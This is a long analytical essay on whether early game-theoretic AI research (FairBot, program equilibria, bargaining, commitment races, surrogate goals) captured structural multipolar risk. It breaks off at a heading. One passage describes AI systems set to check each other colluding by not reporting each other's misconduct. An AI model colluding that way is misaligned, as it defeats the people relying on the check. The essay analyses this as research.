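# What Bargaining Models of Superintelligent AI Capture and Miss About Structural Risk

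## The dispute over early research on interacting AI systems

AI safety researchers study how to build systems that are more capable than people and still do what people want. Much of the early work, from the 2000s and 2010s, focused on a scenario in which a single system improves itself until no rival can resist it, and its goal then determines what happens to everyone. Theorists usually described that system as a coherent maximizer, an agent whose choices all serve one stable utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). The alternative is a multipolar future, in which several actors hold comparable power and the result depends on how they treat one another.

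Critics say that the first picture led the field to neglect risks that arise between many actors. Defenders point to research from about 2013 to 2020 on how advanced AI systems might cooperate, bargain and fight. Researchers did this work at two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The critics reply that this work involved several agents but did not analyse structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relations between actors rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

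### Charge and defence

An early statement of the charge appeared in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. Its author reviewed the groups then working on safe AI and found that nearly all of them focused on controlling a single system. By the author's count, only three people, including the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had researched futures with many powerful agents, though the Foundational Research Institute had shown some interest. The author thought such futures likely if no single system takes over, reasoning that if superintelligence comes too slowly for one system to outrun all the others, it probably also comes too slowly for a group of three or four to do so. It would then either spread widely or not arrive at all.

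One commenter objected that this changed less than it seemed to, because they already expected a world full of superintelligent systems, and each owner in that world would still need a system that does what its owner wants. The commenter asked which interactions between agents change the technical problem, and the author named two. Factions with good intentions can end up fighting because each fears the other, and agents who start from different assumptions can interpret the same evidence in ways that increase their disagreement. Much of the later dispute is about the author's claim that someone could know the values of every agent in such a world and still be unable to predict where it was heading.

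A 2026 essay called the two pictures "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". Under monotheism, one AI ends up controlling everything, so its builders get one attempt at giving it the right goals. Under polytheism, many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate for a long time, and people can learn from the failures of the early ones. The essayist thought that most discussion had assumed monotheism until recently, and leaned towards polytheism without much confidence. To win outright, a system would have to double its own capability several times while it was still ahead of its nearest rival. If each new model takes three to six months to train, a lead of a few months leaves time for very few doublings, and the slower rivals can form a coalition against the leader during that time.

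Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, also made this charge. His listed interests include open-source game theory, the study of players who can read each other's code. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), he traced the narrow framing to MIRI's 2015 technical agenda, which set out the problem of aligning a single AI with a single human principal. He thought this was a reasonable place to start, since mathematicians begin with the simplest nontrivial case, but he objected that friends of MIRI kept defending the framing because they were defending the institute. He also wrote that influential people in this community, sometimes including himself, had for a time deliberately avoided discussing competing developers. They feared that companies and states would start to fight over whose values a powerful AI would serve.

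Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, disputed this in the discussion below *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*. His impression, not based on a count, was that under 2 per cent of papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were about several interacting AIs, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of work in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, where most early safety research came from. He agreed with Critch that alignment researchers avoid arguing about who should hold power, but said they think a great deal about how conflict works and how it stops people from getting what they all want. Critch answered that he was comparing them with the people most skilled at shifting power, who he said will shape the future, and not with average AI researchers.

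Christiano named no institute, but MIRI and CLR worked on the topics he listed: game theory among AIs, bargaining solutions, protocols for reaching cooperative arrangements, and designs that make bargaining less likely to fail. A defender can therefore cite their papers. Christiano estimated how much attention interacting AIs received, but his estimate doesn't cover what kind of interaction the researchers had in mind, which is the subject of the critics' reply.

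### The reply as an argument

No single text contains the critics' reply. Its parts come from the 2017 post and the exchange beneath it, from three posts that Critch published in 2020 and 2021, and from the essay on monotheism and polytheism. None of these writers put all the parts together, and some of the parts are older than the defence they are supposed to answer. Assembled into one argument, the reply runs:

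1. The early research modelled a few coherent, mutually transparent agents.
2. Important risks from AI are diffuse, gradual and structural.
3. Such models cannot represent those risks.
4. So the early research does not answer the charge.

The closest source for (1) is Critch's *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), which sorts research fields by the simplest social situation each applies to. Critch placed agent foundations, the study of basic definitions and theorems about agency, including decision theory and game theory, under situations with no humans and one AI. He guessed that MIRI produced about half the world's progress in the field. On a scale he admitted was subjective, he gave it 3 out of 10 for helpfulness against existential risk and 8 out of 10 for educational value, but he credited it with showing that transparency between parties can help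 them cooperate, a finding from work on programs that read one another before they act. The word "few" in (1) comes from the 2026 essayist, who divided polytheism into an oligopoly of a small number of AIs, which game theory can model directly, and a world of innumerable AIs, which calls for the large-population tools of economics and evolutionary theory.

Premise (2) is most clearly Critch's. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presents several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. The stories differ in who does what and when, but they all end the same way. Critch attributes this to what he calls an agent-agnostic process, which leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough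 to stop such a process, and might even be harder than changing the structure around it.

Two readers who later reviewed the post disagreed about how important structural risks are. One praised it for showing that the danger "is not about agency". The other answered that most of the problem is about agency and that the post distracts from it, but agreed that Critch had shown some real structural problems.

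### Two games

Judging (3) requires some familiarity with the models. A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the strategies open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of action. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

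In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two AI systems acting for different companies have made a deal, and each can keep it or cheat. In each cell, the first number is system A's payoff and the second is system B's.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

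If B keeps the deal, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by keeping the deal and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. Both cheat, and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer the outcome in which each gets 3. Neither system has made a mistake or wants to harm the other, but they lack a way to bind themselves. If each could prove beforehand that it would keep the deal provided the other did, they could reach the better outcome. Agents that can read each other's code might be able to supply that proof, which explains much of the early interest in code transparency.

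The calculation also shows why coherent maximizers appear so often in this literature. Game theory describes a player only by its options and a fixed set of payoffs, and assumes it always tries to get the highest payoff it can, so the standard player is already a coherent maximizer. An analyst has to represent a company whose departments want different things, or a ministry whose purpose shifts over twenty years, as a single player with fixed payoffs before applying the table to it.

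The model can also include repeated play. After each round, another follows with probability *d*, and each system keeps the deal until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. If both keep the deal throughout, each has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − *d*). A system that cheats in the first round gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Purely self-interested players can therefore cooperate in equilibrium if they expect to keep meeting.

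In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs are the same four numbers as before, but the two lowest are swapped. A driver who swerves alone now gets 1, and if neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other, going straight against a driver who swerves (5 rather than 3) and swerving against one who goes straight (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the opponent goes straight with probability *p*, swerving yields 3 − 2*p* on average and going straight yields 5 − 5*p*, which are equal when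 *p* is 2/3. If both drivers go straight with this probability, they crash four times in nine on average.

In Chicken, one player can avert the crash by yielding, so an engineer could prevent it by making just one driver cautious. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who reforms alone gets 0 while the other gets 5, and the incentive to cheat is as strong as before. Critch's agent-agnostic processes look more like the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a company that withdraws from the race leaves its place to a competitor. So even an elementary game captures part of what premise (2) describes, an outcome that everyone dislikes and nobody in particular brought about. But it leaves out the gradual change and the many participants, because it has only two players and its payoffs never change, even in the repeated version.

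### How much the third premise claims

Premise (3) has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, these particular models, with their two or three maximizers and their readable code, miss the diffuse and gradual risks. On the strong reading, any game-theoretic model must miss them. The argument requires only the weak reading, because the charge concerns research already done. The strong reading would also imply that no future model of strategic interaction could do better.

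The main critics do not hold the strong form of the objection. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a good result. Critch also listed the race to the bottom on safety standards as an example of such a process, citing Stuart Armstrong's mathematical model of an AI race. He complained that few people think technically about both existential risk and agent-agnostic processes. The 2017 post also called for more game theory, arguing that a theory that ignores the details of its players should apply to many different futures.

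An unnamed commenter on *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* came closest to the strong form, arguing that power is partly recursive. A ruler has power because others obey, and they obey because the ruler has power. Everyone watches everyone else and adjusts, and a rumour can start a stampede. Concepts such as equilibrium and common knowledge exist for cases like this, but the commenter thought they were still far from describing most of the power dynamics that matter. Another commenter disagreed and pointed to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work on threats and bargaining deals with such stampedes. The second commenter seems right about this example, because a Nash equilibrium describes choices that depend on one another. The first commenter's judgment is also about the present state of the tools and doesn't prove that they must fail.

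The step to (4) also has a gap, because (4) follows from the other three only if the charge concerns slow, structural harm in particular. If the charge is that nobody looked beyond the lone maximizer, the existence of the early research refutes it, and the critics' reply changes the subject. If the charge is that the field neglected dangers between actors, research on conflict and failed bargains answers part of it, because a war between two AI systems is such a danger. The 2017 post does not settle which charge was meant, since its examples include arms races and war alongside economic competition and the gradual evolution of agents that care about nothing of value.

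## What the early cooperation and conflict research modelled

The first premise of the critics' reply is that the early research modelled a few coherent and mutually transparent agents. This fits MIRI's work much better than CLR's. Researchers at MIRI asked when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate, and they answered mostly with theorems. Researchers at CLR studied war, threats and failed bargains between powerful AI systems, and they borrowed many of their models from the study of international relations.

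### Programs that read each other

In 2004, before MIRI's work on code-reading players, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs read each other's source code, and each then outputs a move. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains this as a second game on top of the first, in which each player's move is to choose a program. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this second game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

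Tennenholtz's example was a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the two companies whose AI systems can keep a deal or cheat, if both companies submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both systems keep the deal, and each company gets 3. If one company switches to a program that differs in any way, the other company's CliqueBot finds the mismatch and cheats, so the company that switched gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, so both keep the deal in a single round without a court to enforce it, an outcome that the ordinary game rules out.

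Code transparency adds a better equilibrium to the game, but mutual cheating remains an equilibrium too. No program can get a payoff of more than 1 against a program that cheats regardless of its opponent's code.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Critch points out that two copies will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code, even though comments don't affect how a program runs, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could give the program a list of approved opponents, but someone would have to compile it by hand. If each program instead simulates the other, which seems more natural, each ends up simulating the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

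### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that decides whether to cooperate by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs because one can encode programs and proofs as numbers. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

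Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has code that lets it go first. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them at first made the same mistake he had. They expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that shows why this is wrong. The notation □P means that a proof of P exists. According to Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P (if P has a proof, then P is true), it also proves P. It can therefore prove □P → P only for statements that it can prove anyway, although one would expect a sensible system to accept □P → P for every P. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that when P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness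 theorem: a system of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps.

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B. By the same reasoning, □B → A. Peano Arithmetic can prove both implications, because they only restate what the code does.
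2. So if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each part. Combined with step 2, this gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Step 3 is what Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of P. Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".

A proof that both will cooperate therefore exists, and because it exists, both do.

Step 4 can feel like a trick because it relies entirely on the theorem. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the underlying argument in words. It starts with a sentence, Ψ, which states, "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose Ψ had a proof. One could then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and from these two facts derive that both programs will cooperate. So a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of cooperation, and the programs respond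 to a proof of cooperation by cooperating. This establishes that if Ψ has a proof, both cooperate. That is what Ψ states, so the reasoning has proved Ψ, and cooperation follows. Because Ψ refers to itself, the argument avoids an endless chain of "I will if you will."

The two programs don't need to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different axioms, within limits. The pair is also stable, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) attempts its own derivation of this result. If a company replaces its FairBot with a program that cheats, the other FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so the company gets 1 instead of 3.

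The outcome depends on whether a program looks for proof of cooperation or proof of defection. Critch and colleagues call FairBot's design DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with a mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with large enough search limits will both defect, even though cooperating by default sounds friendlier, because the same theorem applies with the moves reversed.

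FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn its designer 5 instead of 3. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator, and its inventors prefer it for that reason.

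FairBot follows a rule, and would follow it even if someone changed every number in the payoff table, so it does not maximize anything. The critics are right that a program game contains coherent maximizers, but these are not the machines but their designers, who compare programs by their payoffs.

### Proof limits and partial views

The FairBot argument sets no limit on the length of proofs, and no real machine can search them all. Critch, then at MIRI, gave each program a limit of *k* characters per proof. If *k* is very small, a FairBot cannot complete any proof and defects even against an unconditional cooperator. For larger limits, he proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the limit, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove, for every *k*, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most f(*k*) characters, then p(*k*)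 is true. If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. For two FairBots, f(*k*) is *k*, so they cooperate once the limit is large enough.

The result extends to any two fair agents, where a fair agent is roughly one that cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within its limit, with some extra allowance for the length of the opponent's code. It is less clear how much of the rest of the theory carries over to bounded programs. Barasz and colleagues had written that all their theorems would, given the right parameters. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic could establish this, and listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. They also conceded that searching possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with proof length, though a program that tries likely proofs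 first could be far quicker.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this theory by computer in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. They also showed that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, at least for the proof system they chose. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

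Their work on partial transparency matters more for the critics' premise. In their model, a program receives probabilities over the programs its opponent might be, instead of reading its opponent's code. These probabilities can convey anything from certainty to no information. Suppose a company can replace a system that keeps the deal with one that cheats, and the other side's system can't tell the two apart. The other side's response then can't depend on which system the company uses. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when both sides can always make such undetectable changes, and neither picks its program at random, the program game has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides cheat. The cooperation FairBot achieves therefore depends on each side being able to detect the relevant differences in the other's behaviour.

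To find out how much transparency cooperation requires, they ran experiments with eight programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with, and they called that minimum probability its caution. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, both sides defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and simulated populations in which higher-earning programs become more common reached it every time. At a caution of 0.5 the threshold was only 0.14, while a caution of 1 required full transparency. The outcomes of some pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic, and the sharp thresholds assume one answer to it. Under the other answer,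 high transparency still sustains full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

The earlier papers treated cooperation between programs as the goal, but Duclaux and colleagues consider a case where it is dangerous. Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another. If two systems both fail to report each other's misconduct, they are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, against the interests of the people who set up the check. In that setting, a designer would want the systems to have less information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues describe their programs as toys and leave open how to extend the results to large neural networks.

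### Bargaining and the costs of war

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out CLR's research agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between actors who have transformative AI, which is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include war, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. A social dilemma is a game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but individual incentives can lead them to defect.

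War puzzles theorists of rational choice because it is wasteful. Two sides that know roughly how a war would end could agree on that result at once and avoid the destruction. Clifton borrows three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon for why they might fight anyway. The two sides may be unable to commit to the terms, they may have private information and gain by misrepresenting it, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

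An example that Clifton credits to the political scientist Robert Powell casts doubt on the last explanation. Two countries dispute a territory and agree on each side's chance of winning a war over it. Clifton states the example in letters, but we use numbers here. Let the territory be worth 100 to each side, let the first side have a 0.6 chance of winning, and let each side lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting then gives the first side 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 on average, and the second side 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. The first side will accept any share above 45, and the second will accept any share above 25, which leaves up to 75 for the first. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the first side more than 45 and less than 75 to war. This range is 30 wide, which equals the 15 that each side would lose by fighting, added together.

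If nobody can split the territory, the two sides can hold a lottery by running a war simulator that both trust. Whoever wins the simulated war takes everything. The first side expects 60 and the second 40, so each expects 15 more than from fighting. Clifton concludes that private information and the difficulty of commitment are more plausible causes of war than indivisible territory.

A small disagreement about who would win can close the range. Suppose the first side puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while the second side, with different information, puts the first side's chance at 0.4. The first now expects 65 from war and the second expects 45, which adds up to 110 when there is only 100 to share. With these costs, no split will satisfy both once their estimates of the first side's chance differ by more than 0.3. They could try to share their information, but each has a reason to exaggerate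 its strength to get a larger share, so neither can trust what the other says.

Clifton cites a model by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay in which each side knows its own strength but can only assign probabilities to the other's. A peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough, because the settlement has to offer each side as much as that side would expect from fighting if it were as strong as it could be. The model assumes that both sides know the costs of war and start from the same probabilities. Clifton doubts that this would be true of real parties, and worries that they would have to bargain over the probabilities before they could bargain over the territory.

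A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when the two sides agree about everything. A 60–40 split is worth little to a side that expects the other to demand the rest later, as it might if power is shifting between them. Clifton thinks AI could change this, since AI systems might be able to inspect one another's workings or alter themselves so that they have to keep their promises. He treats both possibilities as uncertain and asks how AI might make promises less credible than they are between people.

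### Threats and commitment races

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Once a victim has refused, carrying out a threat gains the aggressor nothing and usually leaves it worse off. A rational victim who knows this will refuse, so a rational aggressor won't make the threat. This reasoning fails if the aggressor can remove its own option to back down.

Clifton describes the danger of a commitment race, an idea he credits to Daniel Kokotajlo. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, so each driver wants to do it first. If both do it at once, they crash. AI systems, or the people in charge of them, could rush into binding threats for the same reason, before they have learned much about each other.

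Transparency can make commitment races better or worse. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device in time to stop its construction. But a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw away the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen. Clifton leaves open the question of when transparency makes commitment races worse, so the early research doesn't seem to have simply assumed transparency and counted on its benefits.

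One remedy in the agenda is for an agent to commit to punishing only those who refuse a particular split, rather than anyone who refuses to hand over the whole prize. In the version of Chicken in which two swerving drivers get 3 each, drivers who choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities get 5/3 each on average, because they sometimes crash. An agreement that gives each of them more than 5/3 is therefore better for both than choosing at random. But they have to commit to the same agreement. Clifton calls the method brittle because it fails if they have different ideas of a fair split or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

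Tobias Baumann proposed another remedy, surrogate goals. An agent that expects threats adopts an additional goal that it does not really value, and behaves in threat situations as if it did. The hope is that aggressors will threaten this goal instead of something the agent does value. The following table combines the payoffs Clifton gives for this. The first number in each cell is what the target really gains or loses, and the second is the threatener's payoff.

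| | Threat to the real goal | Threat to the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, the game has two equilibria: one in which the target gives in to a threat, and one in which the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse. The danger is that the threatener plays the first and the target plays the second, so that the threatener carries out its threat and the target loses 10. The threatener's loss is slightly smaller if it threatens the surrogate goal, at −1.9 instead of −2, so it does at least as well by choosing that goal whatever the target does. If the target then refuses, it loses nothing it cares about.

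The target still loses 5 if it gives in, so surrogate goals make extortion less destructive without preventing it. They also work only if the threatener believes the target has the surrogate goal, which is difficult if, as Clifton expects, advanced AI systems have goals that are hard for others to identify. He also notes that an agent might protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate goal, and so on, giving up more resources each time.

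### What the models hold fixed

Each of these models leaves some things for the players to decide and takes the rest as given.

| Model | Players | Payoffs | Rules | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and its relatives | Two designers, with one program each | One Prisoner's Dilemma table | One round, and no changes to a program after submission | Each program has the other's full code |
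| Simulated conflict | Two countries | One territory and one cost of war | Surrender, fight or accept the simulated result | Both accept the same odds |
| Bargaining with private strength | Two sides | Known costs of war | Either side may reject a settlement and fight | Each knows its own strength and the odds on the other's |
| Surrogate goals | One threatener and one target | The target's real values stay the same | One threat, and one reply | The threatener believes in the surrogate goal |

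The last row is a partial exception because the target changes the goal it acts on. But it does so deliberately and in a single step, and the analyst still judges the result by the target's original values. In the other models, the players and their goals stay the same throughout, and nothing the players do changes the options they have next time. These assumptions are reasonable for studying a single crisis between two powerful parties, but less suitable for studying a process whose main effect is to change who the players are or what they want.

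### Where the research was broader

Clifton wrote about a wider range of situations than these examples suggest. He says much of the agenda concerns powerful, agent-like systems with broad goals, which supports the critics, but that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools. He cites Eric Drexler's picture of a future in which many specialised services assist human users and there is no unified artificial agent. He also connects social dilemmas to pollution and the overuse of common resources, which usually involve many parties, none of whom intends the result.

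A section on humans in the loop considers systems in which people still make some of the decisions. Standard game theory predicts human behaviour poorly in several of the relevant situations. In the ultimatum game, for example, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people tend to reject unfair ones. Clifton wants more experiments like this that involve both people and AI systems, because human responses may determine whether a conflict starts.

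He also doubts his models' central assumption of rationality. AI systems, or the people who operate them, "will not necessarily be well-modeled as rational agents", and their behaviour may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no utility function easily captures. He concedes that the formal tools may be of little use for understanding the systems that companies actually build. Careless use of idealised models might even do harm, as some historians think it did in Cold War nuclear strategy.

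The agenda also covers cases without full transparency. It sketches a method in which two learning systems agree on a joint objective and punish departures from it, then compares several ways to detect those departures. In one, a system can't see its counterpart's actions and has to judge from its own rewards whether the counterpart is cooperating. Clifton points out that existing methods assume only two players with no private information, and asks how to relax both assumptions.

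One worked example, which Clifton takes from Caspar Oesterheld, who based it on a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter, has twenty players. Each receives a letter and must reply with C or D without talking to the others. A reply of C gives every other participant $2, and a reply of D gives the sender $5. If all twenty send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, but if all send D, each gets only $5. Whatever the others do, a participant earns $5 more by sending D. The agenda explores the argument that people who reason alike should send C anyway, since each person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. This is a social dilemma in which no participant reads another's code. However, the solution requires all participants to be highly rational in the same way, which is even more coherence than the two-player models assume.

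A research agenda consists largely of questions, and Clifton's mentions common resources and pollution in only a sentence or two, without modelling them. His formal treatment of bargaining has two parties throughout. He also observes that research on program games had mostly been limited to two players and a single round. There were exceptions before the agenda, including work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz, mentioned by Barasz and colleagues, on many-player Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperation survives even if a whole coalition defects. The definition of program equilibrium extends easily to larger groups, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) states it for any number of players. The researchers at the two institutes could therefore have used these tools to model larger groups, but they seldom did.

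Critch and colleagues went further than the agenda by applying program games to organisations. They argue that a company can read another company's bylaws much as a program can read source code. They imagine two institutions, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. Inspectors from each examine the other's policies, culture and staff. The two institutions then sign a document they call a cooperative affidavit, which states that both will cooperate and that anyone who reads the inspection records can see why. The affidavit is not a contract and has no means of enforcement. It is circular in the same way as the sentence Ψ, and they suggest that it would come true for the same reason.

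In the opposite and more worrying case, greater transparency could lead to conflict between two institutions that cooperate only because they know little about each other and would turn hostile on evidence of hostility. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to change their policies before becoming more transparent. They also show that cooperation can survive some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 when *q* is 0.9.

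As a reply to the critics, this paper has two weaknesses. It appeared in 2022, after the period in dispute, and its first author is the critic who had complained about the field's narrowness the year before. (According to the paper, Adam Kalai and colleagues had modelled commitments between human institutions similarly in 2010, but they belonged to neither institute.) The paper also treats an institution much like a program, with a readable description that determines what it will do. It mentions culture and personnel, but only as things for inspectors to record. An institution whose practice slowly departs from its written policies would pass the inspection and then behave differently.

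### How much of the premise survives

"Mutually transparent" is the weakest part of the premise. It accurately describes FairBot and the work that followed from it, which is probably where the critics got the idea. In the bargaining research, the players fight because they cannot see each other's strength or trust each other's promises. If they could do both, they would not fight.

"Few" accurately describes the formal models. Nearly all of them have two players, and the exceptions are either brief or come from other research, like the AI race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which allows any number of teams. "Coherent" is also accurate, though in program games it describes the designers. Clifton pointed out the problem with this assumption but didn't supply a different model.

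The critics would do better to replace their point about transparency with one about change. In the bargaining models, as with FairBot, the players, their payoffs and the rules are set before the game begins, and nothing that happens in the game can change them. That premise would describe the work of both institutes, and it would bear more directly on gradual and diffuse risks than the question of who can read whose code.

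## What makes a risk structural

In the second premise of their reply, the critics describe important risks from AI as diffuse, gradual and structural. "Structural" is the hardest of these words to define. Writers on AI use it in several ways, and a failed bargain between two AI systems can be a structural failure under one definition but not another.

### Incentives as a cause of harm

In the 2010s, analysts mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on the culprit or the faulty machine. They proposed a third perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the conditions under which people compete, and how those conditions affect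 what people do with it.

A possible historical example is the role of railways in the First World War. According to one account, interlocking train timetables meant that a European government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if the account is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

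To prevent misuse, one might change a malicious person's motives or take away their access to the technology. To prevent an accident, one might look for a more careful engineer. Someone who proposes either remedy assumes that changing one agent would make the harm much less likely. From Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective, the level of risk in many situations would stay basically the same if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

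They describe how AI and structure affect each other. AI can change the structure. If better data processing lets a state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival may fear losing its ability to strike back and so have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. The structure can also change how people build AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

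Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three categories: structural causes that precede the harm, causes in AI systems that precede it, and harmful feedback loops. The first two seem to correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. In the third, causes and effects reinforce each other, for example when competition leads companies to automate sooner, which intensifies the competition. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, similarly complains that people who worry about society's dependence on a powerful AI system pay less attention to the chain of events that would lead to it.

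*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as first of all a perspective rather than a class of risks. Taking this perspective means looking for incentives that make even competent and well-meaning actors more likely to do something harmful. Since one can look for such incentives behind any risk, including accidents and misuse, on this view it makes sense to ask how important the structural causes of a particular risk are, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural.

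The post does identify two groups of risks. The first is AI risks with structural causes, like the Uber crash. The second is risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, like a nuclear war that starts because submarines are no longer safe. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. According to a footnote, one could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but the boundaries would be vague. The critics need such a boundary because they claim that the early research stayed on the wrong side of it.

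### The counterfactual test

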